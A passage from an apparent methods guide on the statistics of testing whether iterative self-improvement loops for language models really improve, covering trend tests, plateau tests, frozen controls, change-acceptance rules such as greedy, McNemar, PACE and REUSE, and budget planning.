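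A significant result on Page's test supports only the claim that the rounds do not fall in rank and that at least one of them rises, as Stadler (2017) points out in *The Page test is not a trend test*. He simulated experiments with four independent chains of ten generations, the equivalent of four runs of ten rounds. The first generation always ranked lowest, and the other nine were in random order. Page's test was significant in 51 per cent of these experiments, and in 88 per cent when there were ten chains. In another simulation, scores jumped after the third generation and then fell in every later generation, yet the test was significant 99 per cent of the time. The test also ignores the size of the changes, so a rise of 0.01 points can alter the ranks as much as a rise of 1 point.

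Two related tests suit different designs:

- The Mann-Kendall test needs only one series. It counts the pairs of rounds in which the later one scored higher and subtracts the pairs in which it scored lower. Eight rounds make 28 pairs, and 22 rises against 6 falls give a one-sided p-value of 0.031.
- The Jonckheere-Terpstra test compares independent groups. It takes every pair of candidates from different groups and counts how often the one from the later group scored higher. Rounds of the same run are not independent groups, but the test would suit an experiment that used separate runs for each length, with some stopping after two rounds and others after four or eight.

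### When each round depends on the one before

Rank tests calculate p-values by counting possible orders. Three rounds can be ranked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so a perfect rising order has a one-sided p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. With four rounds, the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. A single run of three rounds therefore can't establish a trend by its order alone. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs at least five rounds.

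This calculation assumes that the rounds are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely when nothing improves. That is true of the base case, where an unchanged generator produces fresh candidates every round. In a real loop, each round starts from the result of the last, so if a rewrite happens to make an instruction slightly better or worse, later versions inherit the change.

A simple model of a loop with no tendency to improve is a random walk, in which each round's true quality equals the previous round's plus a random step that is equally likely to go up or down. A perfect rising order of T rounds then requires only that all T − 1 steps go up, so with exact measurement its probability is (1/2)ᵀ⁻¹.

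| Rounds | Chance of a perfect rising order, exchangeable rounds | Same, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.00002 | 0.008 |

Slopes have the same problem. Suppose quality in the running example typically drifts up or down by 0.1 points a round. By round 8, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.26 points, close to the 0.3 assumed earlier. A test that accounts only for the noise in each round's average would find a significant slope in about 43 per cent of runs, half of them upward. In most of those runs the outputs did change, but that is not evidence that the procedure tends to improve them.

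Independent runs solve this problem if the analyst reduces each run to one number, such as its slope, total gain or Mann-Kendall count. When a loop drifts without direction, that number is as likely to be negative as positive, however strongly the run's rounds depend on each other. A sign test or a t-test on the R numbers is therefore valid, provided R meets the minimums given earlier.

Using runs as blocks does not make Page's test valid here, because the test still assumes that every order within a run is equally likely. Stadler notes that Page did not design the test for dependent measures. If eight rounds follow a random walk, the test would give a false positive for a rise about 17 per cent of the time at the nominal 5 per cent level, and collecting more runs would not reduce this rate. Stadler suggests instead a method from environmental statistics that adds up the Mann-Kendall counts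 of several series. The basic version has the same weakness, with a false-positive rate of about 20 per cent here, but a t-test on the runs' separate counts avoids this problem.

### A rise in every round

To show that every round of an eight-round run beats the one before, an experimenter has to find a significant rise at each of the seven steps. These tests don't need the stricter threshold that analysts usually apply when any one of many tests could produce a false finding, because the claim is accepted only if all seven pass. If even one step brought no rise, it would pass its own test at most 2.5 per cent of the time with the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the whole claim can't be falsely accepted more often than that.

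Requiring all seven steps to pass gives the procedure low power. If each step's test has 80 per cent power and the tests are independent, the probability that all seven pass is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent. The real figure is somewhat lower because neighbouring steps share a round, so an unusually high score in round 4 makes the step from 3 to 4 look larger and the step from 4 to 5 look smaller.

For an overall power of 80 per cent, each of the seven steps needs a power of 0.8^(1/7), or 96.9 per cent. The true rise at each step must then be 1.96 + 1.86 = 3.82 standard errors instead of 2.80. If the rise stays the same, this requires (3.82/2.80)², or 1.86, times as many candidates. In the running example, a rise of 0.44 points at every step, or 3.1 points in total on a 10-point scale, would need about 300 candidates per round instead of 160. A more realistic rise of 0.1 points a step would need 5,800,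 as shown in the first table.

With only 160 candidates per round, a loop whose true reward rises by 0.1 points every round will still show a drop at about one step in four, or nearly two drops per run. A drop in the graph is therefore weak evidence against steady improvement.

Some methods seem to avoid this drawback by assuming part of the conclusion. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, proposed a test based on the smallest of the steps' t-statistics. Romano and Wolf show that its threshold is correct only if the true sequence either rises at every step or never rises at all. The threshold is calculated for the case in which every step is flat. Eight independent round averages would then rise at every step in only one of 40,320 experiments on average, so a threshold that 5 per cent of experiments pass must accept some series in which the average falls between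 rounds. If six steps are large rises and one is flat, such a test can wrongly indicate a rise at every step most of the time. Romano and Wolf prove that its error rate can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

Isotonic regression makes a stronger assumption. It finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data by averaging neighbouring rounds that are in the wrong order. Averages of 5.0, 5.3, 5.1 and 5.4 become 5.0, 5.2, 5.2 and 5.4. This is a sensible way to smooth a curve that is known to rise, but the fitted curve is not evidence of a rise. Even when eight rounds are exchangeable, and so have no trend, the fitted curve rises somewhere in seven experiments out of eight.

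Another shortcut is to start from the hypothesis that every round improves and look for evidence against it. As Romano and Wolf point out, finding none is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. With this approach, a very small experiment would almost always appear to confirm steady improvement.

### Whether improvement has levelled off

An experimenter who claims that a loop was still improving when it stopped has to show a rise in the late rounds alone. In the running example, the slope of a line fitted to rounds 5 to 8 has a standard error of 0.112/√5, or 0.05 points per round. If reward is still rising by 0.1 points a round, a test of this slope will detect the rise only about half the time. The experimenter also has to decide which rounds count as late before seeing the scores, because a short rising stretch is easy to find in any noisy graph.

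To claim a plateau, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant late slope is not enough. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 0.1 points a round, the test establishes a plateau when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the late slope lies between −0.1 and +0.1. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one to rule out a slope of +0.1 or more and the other to rule out a slope of −0.1 or less.

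With 160 candidates per round, the interval extends 0.082 points each way, so the estimated slope would have to be within 0.018 of zero to show a plateau. Even if the loop has levelled off, this happens only about 28 per cent of the time. For 80 per cent power, the experiment needs about 340 candidates in each of the four rounds. Many runs will therefore have too little data to show either continued improvement or a plateau. The experimenter can then report the slope and its interval without claiming either.

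### What a frozen control detects

Repeating the run doesn't remove errors that recur in every run. If annotators grow more lenient over the rounds, every run's slope rises, and the t-test can be significant even if the model hasn't improved. A frozen control, which is an unchanged copy of the starting model put through the same rounds, scoring and analysis, can reveal such an error. Any improvement it shows must come from the measurement. Subtracting the control's gain from the loop's removes errors that affect both equally. In the running example, this raises the standard error of the gain from 0.16 to 0.22 if the control has as many candidates as the loop.

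The control cannot show how much a loop would drift by chance, because its generator never changes. Measuring that drift requires independent runs or loops with shuffled feedback.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen control to audit language models that train on their own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems for three rounds. In one method, STaR, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. In another, it trained on solutions that agreed with the majority of its own answers. As a positive control, they also trained it on solutions from a much larger model (distillation) to check that the audit could detect a real gain.

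The study looked at individual problems as well as average accuracy, because an average can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. The model answered every test problem 128 times at the start and after each round. Xu and colleagues identified seven measurement failures, each of which would have produced a false conclusion.

| Failure | Apparent finding | What a better measurement found |
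|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | The untrained model loses 9 of 200 problems and learns 6 | With 128 answers per problem, it loses 1 and learns none |
| One success in 128 counts as a new ability | The untrained model gains 7 of 25 problems it had never solved | All seven were single lucky answers |
| A fixed limit on answer length | Distillation destroys the most abilities | The limit cut off its longer answers, and accuracy on finished answers rose from 66 to 85 per cent |
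| Too few problems | Two training methods do not differ | A pilot recorded 24 changes per method where about 249 were needed |
| One training run | Majority-vote training does less damage than STaR | Two further runs reversed the order |
| A safety test with 10 prompts | Refusals of harmful requests fall by 10 points | Three tests with 50 prompts found falls of 5, 1 and 0.5 points |
| One measurement of the frozen control | Requiring two successes removes all false gains | Over 110 comparisons, the false-gain rate was 5.8 per cent |

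The first failure occurred even though the model always chose its most likely next word, which should make its answers repeatable. It happened mainly because the server processed many requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic and can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the number of problems whose verdict changed fell from 16 to 4 out of 200.

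The second failure concerns the expansion rate, which is the share of problems unsolved in a model's first 128 attempts that it solves at least once after training. Researchers use it to separate new abilities from better use of old ones. When Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice, its expansion rate was 7/25, or 0.280. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 128 attempts about 28 per cent of the time, and will then probably solve the problem in a second set of attempts.

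Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, because every training run began with one. Treating one evaluation as "before" and another as "after" gave 110 ordered pairs, with an average expansion rate of 0.176 and a range from 0 to 0.364. STaR scored 0.320, and majority-vote training scored 0.364, 0.167 and 0.192 in three runs, all within the untrained model's range. Distillation scored 0.545 to 0.667, clearly above that range.

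The obvious fix is to require two successes instead of one. Under this rule, the untrained model's rate was 0.058 over all 110 pairs of evaluations, although it fell to zero on the first pair. A control needs to be repeated as much as a loop does, because estimates from four evaluations of the untrained model ranged from 0.022 to 0.098, and it took nine evaluations for the estimates to settle within 0.02 of the final figure.

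The replacement test combines the eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and uses Fisher's exact test to compare this with the 128 attempts after training. It sets no threshold on the number of successes. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If nothing had changed, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts, and the chance that both would be in the last 128 is 0.007. For a single success the chance is 0.083, which is too high to count as evidence of improvement. Because the test is run on each of 60 problems, Xu and colleagues applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of all detections.

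To check the test, they treated each of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model in turn as the "after" result, and the test detected no improvement in any of them. For the trained models, they looked at 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved the solve rate on 8 to 11 of these problems in each run, while the self-training methods improved it on 0 to 2. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between distillation and majority-vote training was not significant. The data therefore support the claim that distillation helps with rarely solved problems, but leave open whether it made impossible problems solvable.

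Results varied widely between training runs. Xu and colleagues divided the number of problems a model lost by the number it gained. For STaR, the ratio was 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 in three runs. For majority-vote training it was 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so the model gained more problems than it lost in only one run. A standard confidence interval from the first run accounted only for the choice of problems, so its range of 0.46 to 0.79 did not reflect the variation between runs. A version with reinforcement learning was even less stable on hard competition problems. It collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs, after one, two and three rounds of training, although each run used the same problems in the same order.

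The round-by-round accuracies also show why the four senses of steady improvement need separate tests. The accuracies come from single runs on 1,163 medium-difficulty problems.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 55.0% | 59.0% | 59.1% | 60.6% |
| Majority-vote training | 55.0% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

With 128 answers to each problem, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of at most 0.2 points from random variation in the answers. For these problems and these two runs, both methods clearly ended above their starting point. STaR's measured accuracy rose in every round, which has a p-value of 0.042 if the rounds are exchangeable, but the 0.1-point rise in its second round is well within the noise. Majority-vote training fell by 1.5 points in its last round, far more than the noise could explain. Neither run therefore supports the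 claim that every round improved. The STaR run also lost 106 problems that the model could solve at the start, compared with a median of 8 for frozen controls with the same number of evaluations.

The study covers three short rounds of training on one small model, so it does not show that self-training can never produce new abilities. Its count of lost problems is higher than a typical test would give, because Xu and colleagues chose problems that the model solved about half the time. The measurement failures apply more widely, because most of them come from comparing two noisy counts.

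### More iterations in a recipe search

A search can also raise its own scores without improving the quality the experimenter cares about. *Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) adapted FunSearch, an evolutionary search originally used for mathematical problems, to write recipes for a baking competition. In each iteration, one language model saw high-scoring earlier recipes and wrote new ones, and a second model scored the new recipes against the competition's criteria. After the search, four language models rated the creativity of each run's best recipe from 1 to 5.

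Recipes from searches of 5, 15 and 30 iterations had average creativity scores of 3.921, 3.835 and 3.927. These averages do not rise steadily, and even three averages in perfect rising order would give a p-value no lower than 0.17. Compared with a single iteration, repeated search raised the score inside the loop from 4.00 to 4.71, but final creativity stayed at about 4.1.

This is partly because the search optimized a different score. Creativity was one of four criteria for the recipe, along with taste, appearance and crowd appeal, and 30 per cent of the score was for an accompanying story that the final ratings left out. The loop also used its score to select candidates, so some of the rise probably came from having more candidates from which to pick a lucky high score.

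Anderson and colleagues conclude that additional iterations alone do not improve creativity. Their data are consistent with this but don't rule out a modest gain. Individual recipes from the 30-iteration searches had a standard deviation of 0.41. If each setting had 30 recipes, as in the study's second experiment, the difference between 5 and 30 iterations would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.20 to +0.22. For comparison, the recipes from the longest searches scored 0.29 points above a sample of human competition entries. All the ratings came from language models, including one that had also scored recipes inside the loop, so the study cannot show whether people would have noticed a difference.

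## Accepting changes and stopping while the experiment runs

During a run, a loop usually uses the same noisy scores to select which changes to keep and to determine when to stop. Each comparison between a new version and the current one is in effect a significance test. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a useless change, 20 independent tests of useless changes have a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one. Keeping every change that scores higher is much more permissive, because a change with no true effect scores higher about half the time, ignoring ties.

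Stopping at a good-looking round has the same problem. If the experimenter in the running example tests each new round against round 1 and stops at the first "significant" rise, the false-positive rate is the same 11 per cent as for picking the best later round afterwards, because both methods produce a false positive if any later round passes the test. Collecting more data until a result becomes significant also raises the false-positive rate. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches of data, the rate is about 14 per cent.

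Reusing the same tasks also violates the significance test's assumption that nobody chose the candidate by looking at the test data. The proposer writes new candidates in response to earlier scores on those tasks, so a candidate may suit those 16 questions and no others. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level among the planned tests corrects for the number of tests but not for the candidates' dependence on earlier scores.

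### Four rules for accepting a change

When tasks are scored right or wrong, a win is a task that the candidate gets right and the current version gets wrong, and a loss is the reverse. With ratings, the experimenter can count a win whenever the candidate scores higher on a prompt, but the tests then measure how often the candidate wins, not by how much.

*Greedy acceptance*, the rule used in the keep-if-better loop, accepts the best-scoring candidate if it has more wins than losses. It detects small improvements but has no protection against candidates that win by luck.

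*A McNemar test* applies the sign test described earlier to the tasks where the two versions' results differ. At the one-sided 5 per cent level, a candidate passes with five wins and no losses or with seven wins and one loss, but not with six wins and one loss. With 16 tasks, a candidate therefore needs a measured gain of at least five tasks, or 31 percentage points.

*Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on one half of the tasks and keeps it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. The confirming score is free of the winner's curse in the first round, but each decision uses only half the data. The version that Hu and Tang tested accepts any positive difference on the second half, so a candidate with no real improvement still passes almost half the time. Later rounds reuse both halves, so the confirming half gradually becomes part of the selection data.

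*A Bayesian threshold* takes into account that most proposals may be harmful. If true effects and errors are normal and the errors are independent,

smallest gain worth accepting = −(average true effect of proposals) × error variance / variance of true effects

Suppose a loop rewrites one essay, and its rewrites are on average 0.5 points worse than the current version, with a standard deviation of 1. With one rating per version, the measured difference has an error variance of 2, and the acceptance threshold is 0.5 × 2/1 = 1 point. A rewrite with a measured gain of 0.7 points has an expected true effect of −0.1, so the loop should reject it. With ten ratings per version from different annotators, the threshold falls to 0.1 points, so greedy acceptance is nearly right when measurement error is small. The experimenter needs a pilot to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the rewrites'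 true effects, and errors in those estimates make the threshold less accurate.

### Testing by betting

All of these rules fix the number of tasks in advance. An anytime-valid test lets the experimenter check the result after every task and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies such a test to the decision to accept a change.

The test works like a betting game. The experimenter starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it on the candidate at every task where the two versions differ. PACE bets half, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better, wins are no more likely than losses, so no bet raises the expected wealth. PACE accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

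Ville's inequality limits how often a player reaches a high wealth by chance in a fair game. Suppose a player stops as soon as their wealth reaches 20. No stopping strategy can make a fair game profitable, so the player's average final wealth is at most the starting wealth of 1. If a share p of games ends with at least 20, those games contribute at least 20p to the average. So p is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent, however often the player checks.

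Seven straight wins give a wealth of 1.5⁷ = 17.1, just short of the threshold, and eight give 25.6. With one loss, nine wins give only 0.5 × 1.5⁹ = 19.2, so the candidate needs ten wins.

| Losses before acceptance | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

The McNemar test accepts a candidate after five wins and no losses, whereas a test that allows stopping at any time requires at least three more wins in this case.

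The size of the bet also matters. Suppose a candidate is truly better and wins 60 per cent of the tasks on which the versions differ. Betting half the wealth each time is too much for such a small advantage, because each loss undoes about 1.7 wins. The wealth tends to shrink, and it reaches 20 less than half the time even with unlimited tasks. Betting a fifth of the wealth, the best fixed fraction, typically brings it to 20 after about 150 such tasks. The 5 per cent limit holds for any bet the experimenter chooses before seeing the result of the next task.

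### What happened in PACE's experiments

Shawn, an independent researcher, tested the method in June 2026 on small Qwen2.5 models that improved their own prompts. In the main experiment, the models solved school mathematics problems. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it gave a large, known improvement. Each rule used the same 40 problems for its decisions, and Shawn checked the accepted changes on another 120. A change counted as false if accuracy on those 120 did not rise. The table gives averages over five runs.

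| Model and rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

PACE accepted the real improvement and nothing else, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter model it used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. A fixed-size paired test separated the real improvement from the noise equally well, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence at all. The 20-point advantage with the larger model is weak evidence, because greedy acceptance's gains had a standard deviation of 30 points across the five runs.

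A second experiment had no large improvement to find, and the models sampled their answers at random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of them were false. The tests accepted fewer than one change per run. With the smallest model, accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, but there were only three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.1. With the 3B model, all the accepted changes were false, but accuracy stayed the same.

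Many changes labeled false are therefore harmless. In the first experiment, about two thirds of the 3B model's false changes left the measured accuracy unchanged. A check on 120 problems will also label some small real improvements as false.

### What the guarantee leaves out

PACE's 5 per cent limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate separately, and Shawn says it does not cover the whole run. Twenty useless candidates would produce up to one false acceptance on average, even if each were tested on fresh tasks.

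The limit also holds only if the experimenter did not choose the candidate because of its score on the test tasks. Shawn's loop proposed one edit per round, so there were no candidates to choose among. If a loop scores four useless candidates and tests only the best one on the same tasks, the chance of a false acceptance can rise to almost 20 per cent. Multiplying the threshold by four, from 20 to 80, corrects for this and raises the requirement from eight straight wins to eleven. Covering 20 rounds of four candidates requires a threshold of 1,600, or 19 straight wins.

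Even that would not cover the reuse of tasks. Shawn argues that the strict test limits the damage in practice but does not claim to prove it. Hu and Tang point out that reusing tasks and choosing the best candidate each void the guarantee, for the McNemar test as well as for PACE, so they judge the rules by how good the final versions are.

### Hu and Tang's comparison over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three other rules in the pre-registered part of their study, using the four combinations of model and task described earlier. PACE was not among the rules. The table gives results with 16 selection tasks. The first two columns are totals over 32 runs, and the others are average held-out gains in percentage points.

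| Rule | Changes accepted | Of these, harmful | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar | 3 | 0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayesian threshold | 50 | 15 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. The McNemar test accepted only three changes in 32 runs and missed much of the available gain on TREC. On average, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance and the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points behind. Neither difference was significant, but the 95 per cent interval for the Bayesian threshold ran from −4.3 to 0.1, so any benefit is probably small. The Bayesian threshold did worst on GSM8K, where its pilot was a single run.

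With 64 tasks, the differences were smaller. The McNemar test's average shortfall fell from about 5 points to about 1.6, and on GSM8K it did better than greedy acceptance. We would expect this if the test's main weakness is a lack of data.

Hu and Tang also ran small exploratory experiments with a betting test that adjusted its bets to earlier results. With 16 tasks, it accepted no changes in any of its 12 runs. With 64 tasks, it gained 16.0 points on TREC with the 1.5B model, against 17.8 for greedy acceptance, and 5.9 points with the 7B model, against 15.4. Each figure averages three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

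### How both results can hold

The two studies agree that greedy acceptance keeps harmful changes. In Hu and Tang's runs, 28 per cent of accepted changes were harmful, within the range Shawn found. The studies disagree about how much this matters for the final version, and there are several likely reasons.

The most important difference is the size of the available improvements. Shawn's main experiment had one improvement so large that even a strict test would almost certainly detect it. On TREC, useful rewrites were typically worth a few points each, and a test that requires a measured gain of 31 points rejects nearly all of them. Greedy acceptance kept some bad changes, but the good ones outweighed them. Shawn's results show the same trade-off. When he planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, greedy acceptance recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14.

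Reusing the tasks may also make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, because a version that won through a lucky score keeps that score and later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In one exploratory setting, they removed the effect by drawing new tasks every round. Over three runs, the loop then accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but a larger share were harmful and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison is small, and the loops with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates per round.

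Lock-in would explain why the rules looked better when tested on single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with new tasks each time, greedy acceptance with 16 tasks lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian threshold did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance. PACE gained 0.02 points per decision, largely because it rarely accepted a change. The Bayesian threshold's advantage disappeared over whole runs on reused tasks.

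The same mechanism may explain the constant changes in Shawn's second experiment. Hu and Tang's models always chose the most likely next word, and the loop stored each version's score, so a lucky score persisted. Shawn's models sampled their answers, and if the loop collected new answers from the current version for every comparison, an earlier lucky score would not have kept that version from being replaced.

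The choice of rule should therefore depend on the consequences of a false acceptance. A strict test makes sense if someone has to review every change, if changes can cause damage that the score does not measure, or if the paper claims that each accepted change was an improvement. If only the final version matters and a separate test will measure it, greedy acceptance is a reasonable default, and extra evaluations are probably better used to enlarge the selection set than to apply a stricter rule.

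### REUSE: a guarantee for the whole run

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose REUSE, a method that accounts for the number of tests, the choice among candidates and the reuse of tasks together. It is designed to ensure, with 95 per cent probability, that every change accepted during the run is a true improvement.

After each round, REUSE tells the proposer only which candidate was accepted, if any, and gives it no scores from the evaluation set. The evaluation data can therefore affect later candidates only through the list of past decisions, such as "nothing accepted, then candidate 3". For any given list, the next candidates would be the same whatever scores produced it. This makes an ordinary paired test valid for each possible list, and REUSE divides the 5 per cent among all of them.

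With K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible lists that lead to round t with p accepted changes. The error allowance for one candidate is

0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

By default, half of this goes to the test and half to a lower limit on the gain. With eight candidates per round, as in the running example, a change in round 1 needs at least 11 straight wins. A change in round 8, after two accepted changes, needs at least 29, so a loop with only 20 prompts could not accept one.

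Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one problem, in which a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters adjusted a program that classifies types of forest. They ran the loop 30 times for each method, with 200 rounds per run, and used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each change was real. The table gives results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Rule | False changes / all accepted | Final gain, points |
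|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75 / 390 | 7.04 |
| McNemar test at 5% | 4 / 193 | 6.45 |
| McNemar test at 5% divided by 1,600 tests | 0 / 38 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 |

Greedy acceptance again kept many false changes but ended with a version as good as the best alternative produced. Its worst single change lowered the score by only 0.89 points. Reusing the test examples inflated the reported gain only slightly, by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 with 10,000. This fits a remark by Chen and colleagues that studies of ImageNet and of Kaggle competitions found less overfitting from reused test sets than worst-case theory predicts. It does not imply that errors are small in loops with 16 tasks, where Hu and Tang found much larger ones.

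REUSE's strong result also depended on 20,000 separate development examples. The proposer used them to improve a draft and submitted it to the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that tested a candidate on the evaluation set in every round accepted only one change per run with 2,000 examples. So the error formula alone probably does not explain why REUSE gained so much more than the divided McNemar test. The lower limit on the total gain is valid but very cautious. In another set of runs, it averaged 0.74 points when the gain on separate data was 6.38, so an ordinary held-out test is a better way to report the size of an improvement.

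Few writing experiments have thousands of scored examples. The guarantee also assumes that the evaluation tasks are a random sample from the tasks of interest. It doesn't account for errors in the scores, so annotator drift or a judge's bias can still make a change look like an improvement.

### Stopping without spoiling the final report

An experimenter can stop a loop for almost any reason, provided that the scores behind the decision do not also serve as the evidence of improvement. The following procedure keeps the two apart:

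1. Before the run, set aside held-out tasks and write down the maximum number of rounds, the rule for stopping early and the rule for choosing the final version. Also fix the size of the final test.
2. During the run, use any acceptance rule, and look at the selection scores as often as necessary. Nobody scores anything on the held-out tasks.
3. When the stopping rule applies, freeze the final version.
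4. Generate new outputs from the starting version and the final version on the held-out tasks, and have them scored together, without labels.
5. Report the difference and its interval, whatever the result, along with the round at which the run stopped and the reason.

Step 4 asks for new outputs because new ratings of the old ones remove only part of the luck. Suppose the running example stops after eight rounds and the experimenter picks the round with the highest average. In the base case, that average is about 5.16, although the generator's true average is 5. Half of the excess comes from lucky ratings and half from candidates that happened to be good. Rating the same 160 candidates again gives 5.08, and only a new batch of candidates brings the average back to 5.00. (If the product is one finished essay, new ratings of that essay are enough.)

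Stopping after three rounds without a new best score is sensible because it saves money, but three such rounds do not show that improvement has levelled off. If the underlying quality stays the same, rounds 2, 3 and 4 all fail to beat round 1 about one time in four. A loop that is still improving can also have three unlucky rounds.

If the experimenter sees the result on the held-out tasks and then resumes the loop, those tasks have become selection data, and the next final test needs new ones. Runs that stopped early also have to stay in the analysis, because an experimenter who abandons the runs that start badly and averages the rest will report a gain even if the loop does nothing.

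When it is hard to decide in advance how large the final test should be, the experimenter can use a betting test on a stream of new tasks. Annotators choose between unlabelled outputs from the starting and final versions, and each preference for the final version counts as a win. The test can stop once the wealth reaches 20. The 5 per cent limit applies because the loop has finished and only one version is being tested. But the share of wins at that point overstates the true share, because the test stops when the results look good. If it stops after eight straight wins, for example, the observed share is 100 per cent. An experimenter who wants to report the size of the improvement should therefore collect a fixed number of comparisons.

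## Planning the budget and checking a published claim

An experimenter can collect thousands of ratings and still be unable to test the main claim, for example because the ratings all come from one run. The experimenter can avoid this by first deciding on the claim, then working out how many runs, rounds, prompts, candidates and ratings are needed to test it.

### From the claim to the number of ratings

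The claim has to specify a comparison and the population it covers. "The loop improves essays" could mean that the final version from one run writes better essays than the starting version, or that the procedure tends to produce better versions. One run can support the first claim, but the second requires several runs.

The experimenter then chooses one main statistic, based on how someone will use the outputs. If the experimenter tested the average, best and worst rewards and reported whichever rose, the chance of reporting a false rise would go from 2.5 per cent to as much as 7.5 per cent.

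A pilot supplies the variances. Suppose that for each of 20 prompts, two equally severe annotators rate four candidates from the starting version and four from a later version. This takes 320 ratings, and the estimates are:

- Error variance, E: half the average squared difference between a candidate's two ratings.
- Candidate variance, C: the variance of the candidates' average scores within a prompt, minus E/2.
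- Variance of the change between prompts, D: the variance of the 20 prompts' changes, minus 2 × (C + E/2)/4.

In the running example, the candidates' average scores have a variance of 1.5 within a prompt, so C is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If D is 0.25, the 20 changes have a variance of about 1.0, and subtracting 0.75 gives an estimate of D. But the standard error of that estimate is at least 0.32, which is larger than D.

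Variation between runs is even harder to estimate. With three pilot runs, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. It is safer to plan with the larger of the pilot estimate and the values published for similar loops.

The rise to look for should be the smallest one that would matter to someone using the outputs, not the one seen in the pilot. Experimenters tend to continue after promising pilots, so the gains in those pilots are too high on average. Converting points into a probability may help. In the running example, a late output is truly better than an early one 57 per cent of the time if the rise is 0.25 points, 64 per cent if it is 0.5 points, and 76 per cent if it is 1 point.

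The power formula then gives the number of candidates. For an average, one rating per candidate is usually the best use of the budget, with a second rating on a subset to estimate reliability. If the claim is about the procedure, the experimenter also has to divide the budget between running the loop more often and measuring each run more precisely. With one rating per candidate, split equally between the first and last rounds, the best number is

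ratings per run = √(cost of a run × 4 × (C + E) / variance between runs)

If a run costs as much as 400 ratings and gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best number of ratings per run is about 190, or roughly five candidates for each of 20 prompts in each of the two rounds. If a run costs only as much as 40 ratings, the best number drops to 60, and the experimenter should do more runs with fewer ratings in each.

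Before the main experiment, the experimenter writes down the main statistic, the rounds to compare, the test, the rule for choosing the final version and the treatment of crashed candidates. The number of runs need not be fixed in advance if the rule for adding more depends on the precision of the estimate. Noori and colleagues propose an algorithm for stochastic optimizers that adjusts the number of repeats until the estimate is accurate enough. Such a rule is much safer than adding runs until a result becomes significant.

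### Two ways to spend 3,840 ratings

Suppose an automatic scorer makes all the choices inside an eight-round loop, and people rate new outputs on 20 held-out prompts after the runs have ended. The human ratings play no part in selection, so the averages are free of the winner's curse. The experimenter can afford 3,840 ratings and considers two designs:

- Design A has 1 run, with 8 rounds, 20 prompts, 8 candidates per prompt and 3 ratings per candidate.
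- Design B has 6 runs, with 4 audited rounds, 20 prompts, 4 candidates per prompt and 2 ratings per candidate. It audits rounds 1, 3, 6 and 8.

The table gives the true rise that each design would detect with 80 per cent power. It uses the variances of the running example and a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. Unless otherwise noted, the rise is the total from round 1 to round 8.

| Claim | Design A | Design B |
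|---|---|---|
| Average reward rose in one particular run | 0.36 | 0.54 |
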